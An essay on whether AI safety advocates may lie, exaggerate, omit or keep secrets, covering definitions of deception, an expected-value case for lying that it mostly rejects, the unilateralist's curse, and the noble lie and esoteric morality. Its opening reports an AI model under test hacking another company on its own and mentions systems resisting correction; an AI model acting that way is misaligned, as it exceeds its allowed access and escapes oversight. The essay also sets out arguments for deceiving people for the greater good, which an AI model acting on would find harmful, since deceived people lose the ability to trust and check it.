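# Honesty, exaggeration and concealment in the pursuit of AI safety

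## Lying, exaggerating, omitting and keeping secrets

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Companies are building systems that pursue goals with less and less supervision, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a system more capable than its makers would pursue the goals they intended (researchers call this the alignment problem). They argue that a system with the wrong goals and enough skill at hacking or research could gather resources and resist correction. There have been small incidents in this direction. In July 2026 a model being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic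 researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Everyone who holds this fear has to decide how to talk about it. Campaigners decide what to put on a placard, and policy staff decide what to tell a minister or a member of Congress. Researchers at AI companies owe their employer confidentiality but sometimes think the company is reckless. Executives sell the technology they call dangerous. Eleven days after the AI company Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had to explain a six-week delay in training its next model. He described the delay as proactive in an essay that Scripps News covered in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Directors decide how much to explain when they act, as OpenAI's board did when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. That same year, critics within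 the safety movement accused fellow advocates of lying about how grave they thought the danger was. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "will couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment on his posts.

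People in the field often reduce their view to one number, p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and spread in 2023 after the release of the language model GPT-4. That year, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. Individual estimates range from below 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

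These numbers are less exact than they look, because they often don't specify what counts as doom, by when, or on what assumptions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for extinction. Someone could honestly quote either figure. Dates can also change when an estimate is repeated. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the figure for "this decade", which ends years sooner, though the article itself has Hubinger's version. So the public can receive a more alarming claim than the speaker made, even if nobody lied.

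### One adviser and one legislator

A charge of dishonesty can refer to several different acts, and an invented case helps distinguish them. A policy adviser at a think tank privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%. A legislator with an upcoming committee vote asks her what he should know about AI.

If the adviser answers that extinction is science fiction and that she gives it no thought, she lies. A lie is a statement the speaker believes false, made so that the hearer will believe it. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon, who surveys rival definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), treats a close variant as the traditional one and draws out some consequences. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. If AI turns out to be harmless, the adviser's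 denial will still have been a lie, and a colleague who sincerely predicted doom will have been honest but wrong. A skeptic who thinks the risk is negligible therefore needs evidence about what the people warning of it believe before he can conclude that they are lying. Deceiving someone requires leaving them with a false belief, but a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

She could also lie by overstating the risk, for example by telling the legislator that she puts the odds at 60% when her own estimate is lower. Most exaggeration is harder to identify because it comes from word choice and emphasis, such as saying "will" instead of "could", citing only the worst of several estimates, or sounding confident about a guess. She might also repeat a frightening statistic that she has never checked. This is not lying by the definition above, since she does not believe the statistic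 is false, but some philosophers would say that she deceives the legislator if it turns out to be wrong. In their example, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe persuades a woman that it is, and he has deceived her if the bridge is dangerous.

People can also mislead without lying, by causing a false belief through true statements, selection, tone or silence. Philosophers call misleading people with true statements paltering. In a stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and Mary replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The adviser might palter by saying that the AI systems now on the market pose a low risk. The International Business Times reported that Hubinger wrote much the same about current models in a follow-up to his warning, and added that he was worried about superintelligence,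 meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from systems that improve themselves. Someone who reads both of his statements knows what he thinks. If the adviser passes on only the reassuring part, the legislator will think she is calm, but if she passes on only the 10%, he may think today's chatbots are about to kill him.

Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information can be deception. Suppose the adviser spends half an hour on fraud, deepfakes and lost jobs, all of it accurate, and never mentions extinction. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a person can deceive by omission, even when the hearer merely continues to lack a true belief. Mahon presents the opposing argument that keeping someone "in the dark" is not deceiving them, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. A workable test from Joseph Ellin, in a passage reproduced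 in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, is whether the withholding leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. By this test, the adviser has misled the legislator if he leaves thinking that an expert on AI risk sees nothing worse than fraud, but she has only left him ignorant if he thinks he has had a briefing on fraud.

The legislator may also end up with accurate beliefs about AI and a false one about the adviser. She urges him to require tighter security at AI companies, and her only argument is the danger that foreign spies will steal the software. She believes in that danger, but she doesn't tell him that she came for a different reason, or that her salary comes from a foundation whose purpose is to prevent human extinction. Even if everything she says about spies is correct, he has lost the chance to ask how far her proposal rests on a premise he might reject.

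Refusing to answer is different because the hearer can see it happening. If she says "I'd rather not put a number on it," she conceals the 20%, but the legislator knows he hasn't been given an answer and can press her or ask somebody else. The similar-sounding "I don't have a number" would be a lie, because she does have one.

Keeping a secret can also involve a promise to a third person. A friend at an AI company has told the adviser that a safety test went badly, after she promised not to repeat it, and the friend could lose their job if the story got out. Her promise is a reason to say nothing about the test, though perhaps not a good enough one if the result was very bad. It gives her no reason to hide the 20%, which nobody told her in confidence, or to tell the legislator that she has heard of no worrying results.

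Part of the quarrel over whether safety advocates "lie" is about what the word means. Sissela Bok, in her 1978 book on lying, defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which covers the remark about current systems. The psychologist Paul Ekman also counted withholding information with intent to deceive, which could cover the half hour on fraud. The narrow definition is more useful here because it keeps separate words for separate acts. A critic who shows that an advocate left something out has not yet shown that the advocate said anything she disbelieved. But the definition doesn't settle who is to blame, since a legislator misled by a palter will vote just as badly as one misled by a lie.

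### Who is listening, and whether they asked

The same act can look innocent or serious depending on the listener. Suppose first that the adviser is bargaining with an AI company's lobbyist over the text of a bill. Few people would object if she kept her 20% estimate or her fallback position to herself, and some would let her misstate the fallback too. The philosopher Thomas Carson explains this by saying that a speaker who makes an ordinary assertion warrants its truth and invites the hearer to rely on it. When two hardened negotiators expect each other to misstate their limits, neither gives that warranty by saying "This is the highest I can go."

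That point does not easily extend to an advocate who overstates the danger to a legislator. She may argue that everybody discounts what lobbyists say, so nobody is deceived, but the legislator asked for her opinion and has not agreed to treat the conversation as bargaining. Mahon also notes an awkward result of Carson's account, that a notoriously dishonest person could hardly lie to people who distrust him.

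Newspaper readers are not her adversaries, and they cannot question her. They will also live under any law she helps to pass, so they have some claim to know her real reasons for supporting it. But she doesn't owe strangers a full list of her opinions, and an article about fraud can leave out her other concerns. A colleague has a stronger claim. If he is planning a year of joint work on the assumption that she shares his priorities, her silence wastes his time and limits his choices, and he has probably been open with her.

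The trustees of her think tank have authority over her, but they rely on what she and the rest of the staff tell them to use it. If they are deciding whether to keep funding the AI program and she withholds the belief that drives it, she takes part of the decision away from them. Company law similarly requires officers and directors to give a board the material information it needs. Keeping quiet about a belief can therefore breach her duty to the board, even if it would be ordinary manners with a stranger.

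Whether the hearer asked also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who reads that her company's chief executive resigned for health reasons, knows that he was forced out for mismanaging funds, and lets others go on believing the story. Most people would not expect her to write to the newspaper. But if an investor asked her directly why he had left and she repeated the story, she would be lying. The speaker learns from a question what the hearer wants to know, and the hearer has reason to treat the answer as complete. The adviser may talk about fraud when the legislator asks about it, but she is lying if he asks what worries her most and she says "fraud" when something else worries her more.

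### Pressure from inside and outside

Advocates who feel tempted to lie, exaggerate, omit things or keep secrets often explain the temptation by the Overton window. The Mackinac Center, the Michigan think tank where Joseph Overton developed the idea in the 1990s, describes it as the range of policies that are politically realistic at a given time, because politicians back only what a large part of society regards as legitimate. One of its examples is drunk driving. After decades of advocacy, all fifty American states have tough penalties, and the center says a politician who proposed weakening them would be wildly unpopular. In arguments about AI, people use the term more loosely, for the range of positions a person can voice in public without having them dismissed as extreme.

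The ethicist Rebecca Brown explains on an Oxford University blog that Overton thought a think tank should try to move the window of acceptable policies, not promote policies outside it. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 20% can understate her view by keeping to what already sounds reasonable, or state it plainly and perhaps help to move the window. She can also exaggerate, asking for more than she wants so that her real proposal looks moderate.

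Which of these tempts an AI safety advocate most depends partly on where she works. The inside game means seeking change through influence within companies and governments, and the outside game means seeking it through public pressure on them. AI safety has mostly played the inside game, with people in company research teams, government posts and think tanks, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2026) recounts. Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI play the outside game. An insider needs officials to keep inviting her back, so she is tempted to sound less worried than she is. A protest organizer needs a crowd, so he is tempted to exaggerate. Some people play both games, such as the more than 1,300 staff at AI companies who signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the most automated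 AI development.

Blunt public statements seem to have some effect on legislators. Within days of the posts by Coxon and Hubinger, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) described growing numbers of members of Congress calling for regulation. However, the Hugging Face hack had already led to a bill in July, so it is hard to say how much the posts contributed. By December, Senator Bernie Sanders was telling the Senate that he would reintroduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI (International Business Times, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

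People disagree about honesty here because the stakes seem high enough to justify deception, yet a warning is useful only if people believe it. If the adviser is right about the 20%, most ordinary wrongs look small beside the death of everyone, and it can seem that she ought to tell a lie that would bring a good law nearer. But the legislator cannot inspect an AI system that nobody has built yet, so he has to rely on the word of people like her. Some listeners already doubt that word. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said after the September warnings that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" by companies about to sell shares to the public. Sanders argued that people who dismiss the concerns as alarmist are asking Americans to rely on the honesty of the billionaires in charge. If the legislator catches the adviser inflating her 20% to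 60%, he has a reason to side with the doubters and to discount the next advocate who gives him an honest number.

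## The expected-value argument for deception, and where it fails

An advocate who knows all this may still decide to lie, because the catastrophe she fears is so much worse than losing one legislator's good opinion. Suppose that telling the legislator 60% instead of 20% makes a protective law slightly more likely, and so raises the chance of averting the catastrophe by *p*. (This *p* is unrelated to p(doom).) Let *V* be the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The lie's expected gain, meaning the size of the gain multiplied by its probability, is *p* × *V*. She has to weigh this against *C*, the ordinary harm of lying, which covers the wrong she does the legislator and any trouble she gets into.

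Suppose *p* is 0.1 percentage points and *V* is the lives of the eight billion people now on Earth. Then the lie is worth eight million lives in expectation. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how a single lie changes the odds of human extinction, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. If *p* were a thousand times smaller, the lie would still be worth eight thousand lives, and few ordinary lies do that much harm. Benjamin Ross Hoffman notes in *Taking integrity literally* that simple consequentialist reasoning, which judges acts only by their results, often seems to favor tricking people for the greater good. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes people urging him to lie about the Singularity, the arrival of superhuman AI, because it would win him more supporters.

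### The cost of exposure

So far the comparison assumes that nobody finds out. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes the lie, and *L* the loss if that happens. The lie pays only if

*pV* > *qL* + *C*

It is easy to think of *L* as embarrassment, or at worst the end of a career. But a legislator who learns that she made up the 60% will discount her later warnings, so exposure also lowers the chance of averting the catastrophe. Call that reduction *l*, so that *L* is *l* × *V*. Now *V* appears on both sides. Dividing by it, and dropping *C* because it is tiny beside *V*, leaves

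*p* > *q* × *l*

If *p* is still 0.1 percentage points, but the lie has a 5% chance of exposure and exposure would lose 3 percentage points, then *q* × *l* is 0.15 points and the lie does more harm than good. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is four million lives. If *V* were a thousand times larger, the expected loss would be too. An advocate who says the stakes are too high for scruples has given a reason to ignore *C*, but no reason to think that *p* is greater than *q* × *l*.

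With the same *p* and *l*, lying still has the higher expected value if the chance of exposure is below about 3.3%. *V* also cancels only if exposure damages the effort to prevent the catastrophe. If the liar would lose only her job, the original argument holds. The size of *l* depends on how much trust listeners would actually withdraw, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

*p* is the gain over what honesty would have achieved, so it is easy to overstate. A legislator who hears a calm expert put the chance of human extinction at 20% may be nearly as alarmed as one who hears 60%, so the lie may add little.

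The risk of exposure also grows with repetition. If each lie has a 5% chance of coming out, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty comes out is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A liar can lose her credibility only once, so her expected loss over the twenty is 1.92 points. Her lies stop working once someone catches her, so on average she would tell about thirteen of them, at 0.1 points each, and gain about 1.3 points. If all twenty still delivered their 0.1 points after she was caught, she would gain 2 points and come out slightly ahead. Twenty lies may also come from only a few decisions to lie, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a liar has to keep protecting a lie from the truths that threaten it.

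Much of *l* falls on allies who never lied, because the legislator may stop believing them too. Suppose that 0.5 of the 3 points comes from the adviser's own lost influence and 2.5 from her allies'. If she counts only her own share, the expected loss is 0.025 points and the lie looks well worth telling. She probably hasn't asked her allies whether they accept the risk, since asking would tell more people about the lie. If ten colleagues know that she inflated the figure, and each has a 5% chance of telling someone, the chance of exposure is about 40%.

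### If the liar is wrong about the risk

A lie can do damage even if nobody discovers it. The adviser might be wrong about the danger, or right about the danger but wrong about the law, which could hold back the most careful company and let a reckless one take the lead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she is right. If she is, the lie raises the chance of averting the catastrophe by 0.1 points, as before, but if she is wrong, it lowers that chance by 0.5 points. The expected gain is 0.08 points and the expected loss is 0.10, so the lie has a negative expected value even with no chance of exposure.

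Honest advocates can also be wrong and get bad laws passed. But if the adviser gives her real estimate and reasons, the legislator can take them to someone who disagrees, and a colleague who spots a mistake can tell her. If she says 60%, nobody sees the reasoning behind her 20%, so nobody can check it. Other advocates may repeat the 60% until she hears it back as though they had reached it independently. Her error is therefore likely to last longer if she lies, which is why the 0.5 can reasonably be larger than the 0.1.

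Lying also makes it harder for an adviser to change course. An honest adviser who changes her mind can explain what she used to think and what new evidence moved her, while one who lied has to explain giving up a view she never held. Yudkowsky writes that his ethical inhibitions left him able to recover from deep mistakes he did not know he was making. This is one man's account, and he cannot compare it with a life in which he lied, but the mechanism is plausible.

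### Ten people deciding alone

The calculation changes again when several people could tell the same lie or reveal the same secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error, so a harmful step will be taken if one of them overestimates it badly enough. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the prize.

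If each person independently has a chance *e* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. Suppose ten advocates each consider publicizing the same convenient falsehood, which would do more harm than good, and each misjudges such cases 10% of the time. There is then about a 65% chance that someone tells the lie. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and nobody's estimates are biased on average, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

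The same reasoning applies to disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept quiet. Similarly, if ten people at an AI company know about a failed safety test, the one who most favors telling the press decides whether the press hears about it. But if all ten must approve a public warning, the one who most opposes it decides. If the warning would do good, the same 10% error rate gives a 65% chance that someone wrongly blocks it. So whether the curse is a reason for more secrecy or more openness depends on whether one person can act alone or stop the rest.

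Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. One way to do this is to assume that everyone else has considered the step and declined, then ask whether it still looks good. In one version of their model, where the standard deviation of the agents' errors is 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, each of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. People can also share their evidence first, or take a vote and abide by it.

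These remedies suit decisions about disclosure better than decisions to lie. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether a vote should include everyone the decision affects, but the adviser can hardly ask the legislator and his voters whether she should deceive them. She can consult other advocates, but voting corrects bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, and people in the same movement tend to have similar ones.

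Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle has a serious problem, because many people who acted against the opinion of their peers did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others as examples. It also argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already deter people from acting alone. A commenter on the post says that the model assumes shared aims, which Ellsberg and the officials around him may not have had.

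These cases support leaking more than lying. Ellsberg told the public the truth, and Schindler deceived Nazi officials, so neither is a precedent for misleading a public one hopes to protect. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often limit the curse. A researcher can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate, for example, because later trials can catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories. Lying to a legislator weakens one of the institutions that might catch a mistake about AI.

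### When a lie seems justified

All these comparisons use estimates of *p*, *q* and *l*, usually made by the person who wants to tell the lie. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that this is a reason to distrust the result even when it looks clear. He suggests that people evolved to believe they were seeking power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves once they had it. He compares such a mind to corrupted hardware. A person's belief that seizing power would be righteous is weak evidence, because they would believe much the same if it were a disaster. They cannot notice this themselves, because the conclusion simply looks true to them. He therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

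His examples are seizing power and murder, but the reasoning also applies to lying, as he argues in *Ethical Injunctions*. An advocate who exaggerates may get donations, press coverage and a reputation for seeing further than others. Suppose that a lie is justified on one occasion in a hundred, that she always recognizes those occasions, and that she mistakes one in ten of the others for them. Then about eleven lies in every hundred occasions will seem justified to her and only one will be, so a lie that seems justified has about a 9% chance of being so. These numbers are invented, but the chance will be low whenever justified lies are rare and errors are fairly common.

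The evolutionary story is the weakest part of this argument, since Yudkowsky offers no data for it, and a commenter asked him to show that people in power are more corrupt than others. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people tend to judge in their own favor. That claim is also a reason to distrust arguments for staying silent when silence is convenient. An insider who decides that mentioning extinction would be counterproductive gets to keep her invitations, so she should distrust that conclusion too.

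She could estimate her bias and include it in the calculation, but Yudkowsky argues in *Ethical Injunctions* that the bias could corrupt this correction too, because the same mind would be making it. He adds that people who reconsider their ethics for the greater good always seem to loosen their rules. He also compares lies to bets that pay off several times and then lose all the winnings in a way the bettor hadn't imagined, and so couldn't have included in the calculation.

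The expected-value argument for deception fails even when the stakes are large. When a commenter on *Ends Don't Justify Means* asked what happens if the number of lives becomes enormous, another replied that it then matters even more not to rely on judgment that may be corrupt. Yudkowsky calls his position reflective consequentialism, a way for people who cannot trust their own calculations to get good results. He doubts that he can endorse any rule as absolute, and he does not claim that lying is wrong whatever the results.

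### Lies that still pass

Some lies do pass the test. If *q* falls to 1% and *l* stays at 3 points, the expected loss is 0.03 points, so a lie that gains 0.1 is worth telling. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) argues that *l* would rise as *q* falls. He gives reasons to expect a victim to react about ten times as strongly to bad behavior she had a 5% chance of detecting as to behavior she had a 50% chance of detecting. A penalty must be ten times larger to deter people who are caught a tenth as often. The victim also has a tenth as much evidence about what people do when they expect to get away with it, so she learns more from each discovery. A 50% chance of losing 0.3 points and a 5% chance of losing 3 points both give an expected loss of 0.15 points.

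The pattern can't continue forever, because an advocate cannot lose more influence than she and her allies have. If all of that influence is worth 5 points, a lie that gains 0.1 has a positive expected value once the chance of exposure is below 2%. Christiano accepts that a perfectly hidden lie would be different, but thinks real cases are rarely close to that. People also judge a speaker by her manner, her reasoning and what they know of similar people. His own rule is to act as if each choice will let everyone know that he is the kind of person who would make it.

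One commenter objected that Christiano had not shown his rule to be better than other rules of thumb about honesty. In a comment about six years after the essay, Christiano still endorsed the rule but thought his attempts to justify such norms purely by their results had involved some motivated reasoning. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) adds that people trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. If the legislator knows the adviser would lie whenever the stakes were high enough, he has least reason to believe her when she talks about extinction.

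A lie is most likely to pass the expected-value test when it is told once, to someone whose trust the speaker will never need again. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic program. When a watchman found them, Haukelid told him that they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky retells the story in *Ethical Injunctions* and says he cannot object to what Haukelid did, though he thinks Germany very probably would not have built the bomb anyway. Later exposure could not undo the sinking, so *q* hardly mattered. But the watchman was a friend of the saboteurs, and the passengers had no say in the decision to sink the ferry.

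Lying to a Gestapo officer about the people in the basement is an easier case. The officer's trust protects nobody, and few people would think less of the liar afterwards, so *l* is close to zero. Christiano would also lie when declining to answer would give away a secret. An AI safety advocate seldom has a listener like the officer. A company lobbyist may be her opponent, but he also talks to the legislator and would gladly tell them that she made up a number.

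## Secret moral rules and the noble lie

A lie that nobody discovers avoids most of the consequences that make deception unwise. Philosophers have argued about such lies since antiquity. Some have defended the noble lie, a falsehood that rulers or experts tell for the good of the people they deceive. Others have defended esoteric morality, the view that some acts or moral doctrines are right only if most people do not know about them. Both ideas appeal to a person who thinks she sees a danger that others miss, because they give her a reason to exempt herself from the ordinary rules of honesty.

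### Plato's myth of the metals

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and his companions plan an ideal city with three classes: rulers, soldiers who assist them, and farmers and craftsmen. Socrates wants to bind the classes together with a story that he admits is false. The citizens will hear that their upbringing and education were a kind of dream, and that they and their weapons were really taking shape inside the earth until it gave birth to them. They should therefore defend the land as their mother and treat one another as brothers. They will also hear that the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and brass into the rest.

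The metals justify a hierarchy that is not strictly hereditary. Children mostly take after their parents, but a ruler must send a son with iron or brass in him down to the farmers and craftsmen without pity, and a farmer's son with gold in him must rise. Socrates also uses the story to restrain the rulers, who may own almost nothing and may not even touch gold or silver. He will tell them they don't need these metals because they have divine gold and silver in their souls.

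Socrates hopes the noble lie will persuade "if possible the rulers themselves, but failing that the rest of the city". The deceivers are the city's founders, Socrates and his friends, and the rulers are among the people they hope to deceive. Glaucon, one of the friends, thinks that nobody in the first generation would believe the story but that their sons and later generations could. Socrates replies that even this would make people care more for the city and for each other.

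If the plan worked completely, nobody in the city would know that the story was false. This would prevent rulers from exploiting that knowledge, but also from withdrawing the story if it started to do harm. Socrates is reluctant to tell it, and Glaucon says he had good reason to be bashful. A little earlier, the two had agreed that being wrong about the truth is an evil, and Socrates does not try to reconcile that with the lie here.

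### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, meaning he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) that appears in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he argues that following rules such as telling the truth and keeping promises generally makes people happier, but that a utilitarian will often find cases in which breaking one would do more good. Sometimes the exception suits only people with unusual intellect, temperament or character. A community of enlightened utilitarians could recognize such an exception openly, but in the actual community, announcing it might weaken the ordinary rule and do more harm than the exception does good.

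So whether a person should break a rule depends partly on who will find out. The chance of exposure also mattered for the adviser's lie to the legislator, but here the harm comes from people who copy the exception.

Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. He also thinks it may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. Some acts may be right if a person can do them fairly secretly, and others only if the secrecy is perfect, which means she should not recommend them even to a friend.

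Sidgwick knows that these conclusions sound paradoxical. Most people would say that secrecy cannot turn a bad act into a good one, and he thinks there are strong utilitarian reasons for them to keep saying so. He therefore adds, in a book on public sale, that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He also allows that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to stay away from utilitarianism, since they would probably calculate badly.

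### The deserter and the surgeon

The fullest modern defense of Sidgwick comes from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, a Polish philosopher, and Peter Singer, who is best known for his work on animals and global poverty. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, argue that his view follows from consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. The paper, which also appeared in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), begins with five tenets:

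- Some acts are right only if nobody, or almost nobody, will find out about them.
- Some people know better than others, or can learn better, what it is right to do in particular circumstances.
- There are at least two moral codes, suited to different categories of people.
- A consequentialist may need to discourage other people from accepting consequentialism.
- Philosophers who support esoteric morality perhaps should not support it openly.

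De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend all five of Sidgwick's conclusions and illustrate them with cases. They think comfortable people ought to give away everything they can spare, but that a public appeal for 10% of income might raise more money. In that case, they argue, a consequentialist should ask for 10% in public, give more herself, and share her real view with a friend who would also give more. To illustrate teaching different things to different groups, they describe an officer who trains a hand-picked team to break terrorists psychologically and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. They say that whether anyone could learn to use such methods only when they were justified is an empirical question they don't need to answer.

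In their third case, a soldier with two small children admits to deserting, for which the mandatory punishment is life in prison. Only the general and one or two people he trusts know. The general gives the soldier duties behind the lines, orders him never to mention the desertion, and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that fathers of young children could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general would be wrong to show mercy openly. Because nobody else finds out, the children keep their father and the army fights as well as before.

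In the hardest case, a surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient who is an ideal organ donor for four dying patients. If he died on the table, nobody would suspect her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that she would be right to kill him, provided secrecy is perfect and success would not tempt her to try again in riskier circumstances. They think people recoil from this because the act is right only under perfect secrecy, and because nobody should recommend it, even privately. Patients who knew doctors might kill them to help others would stop trusting doctors and avoid hospitals.

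But they also say that no real doctor has such foreknowledge, and that telling doctors such killings are sometimes justified would make them more arrogant. In practice, it is probably better to tell every doctor never to consider killing a patient who wants to live. The surgeon they defend is therefore hypothetical, and a real surgeon who decided that she was the exception would be relying on the kind of judgment they want doctors to distrust.

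The general's case is more realistic, and his mistake could be easier to miss. He judges the effect of one pardon, but other generals may be granting secret pardons too, each thinking his is the only one. Soldiers may work out the pattern even if no general talks.

### Government House

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this way of thinking "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say he was picturing white administrators who sit in cane chairs and discuss how best to rule the people outside. The administrators can consult one another and the imperial government, but not the people their decisions affect.

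Singer replied, in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, that the administrators' belief in their right to rule is objectionable but not inherent to esoteric morality. He is right that the general can hide a desertion without thinking himself superior to other people. But Williams's objection does not depend only on the administrators' prejudice. As de Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge, people who discuss their plans only with each other tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits their own side is best. Administrators without the prejudice would still face this problem, because they would not hear from the people most likely to tell them they were wrong.

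This is one of five reasons they give for consequentialists to favor openness in most circumstances. A shared code lets people trust each other. Open discussion allows people affected by a rule to criticize it. Elites of every kind, from nobles to Bolsheviks, have found it easy to justify their own privileges. Moral education is public, so a society could teach a secret code only by teaching selected children separately. And most people would prefer not to be deceived, especially by politicians and doctors.

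Whether this last reason applies depends on what a utilitarian values. If only conscious experience matters, as Sidgwick thought, an undetected lie does not in itself harm the person deceived. If satisfying preferences matters, the lie makes her life worse even though she never learns of it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give the example of friends who praise our work to avoid discouraging us, when we would rather have their honest opinion.

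Williams also objected that a utilitarianism which told everyone to think in some other way would no longer be utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a theory can be true whether or not people ought to believe it. They also doubt that the world would be better with no consequentialists in it. This answers the logical point but leaves open who is allowed to know the theory and who chooses those people.

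### Must morality be public?

Some philosophers think moral principles are by nature things that people can openly know and teach. Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose. John Rawls made publicity a condition on all ethical principles and traced the idea through Kurt Baier back to Kant. Brad Hooker, who also accepts the condition, recounts this in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Bernard Gert included the condition in his definition of morality as a public system that everyone subject to it understands.

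De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that a definition cannot settle whether a person may do something that will have the best results only if it stays secret. She can sensibly ask that question, and ruling it outside ethics does not give her the argument she needs. They deny that she would be claiming a special privilege, because she can accept that anyone else in similar circumstances may do the same. But those circumstances include secrecy, so she will seldom know whether others are using the permission well.

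Rawls derives the condition from the idea that principles of justice come from an agreement, and people cannot agree to principles that are hidden from them. A consequentialist who rejects the agreement can also reject the condition. T. M. Scanlon's version is harder to set aside. He thinks that reasoning about right and wrong is reasoning about what we could justify to other people on grounds they could not reject. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that they are justifying esoteric morality to their readers. But the general cannot justify his pardon to the soldiers who stayed at their posts, because explaining it to them would remove the justification.

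Under Hooker's own theory, rule consequentialism, the right moral code is the one that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. He considers secret exemptions paternalistic and duplicitous, and wrong even when they would do more good. He imagines a million people who understand only very simple rules and one genius who understands better ones, and says the genius should follow the simple rules too, unless doing so would lead to disaster.

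De Lazari-Radek and Singer use Hooker's exception for disasters against him. They suppose that the simple people would flee at the first fright if told to use their judgment, so they can defend their country only if they never leave their posts without orders. The genius sees, correctly, that his platoon cannot hold, and he escapes. A television crew asks why he left. If he explains that the rule has an exception for disasters, the country can no longer defend itself, so he must invent a story. A rule to prevent disasters can therefore require the duplicity that Hooker condemns. Since Hooker counts even one person's death as a possible disaster, they think his theory and theirs would allow secret exceptions in much the same cases.

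This is a good argument against an absolute ban, though it relies on a genius whose judgment is stipulated to be correct. In his reply, Hooker points out an odd result of their view. If blame and punishment are also judged by their results, a person might do the right thing and other people might be right to punish her for it. This isn't contradictory, but it makes blame less useful, because someone who is punished for the sake of the example learns nothing about whether she acted wrongly.

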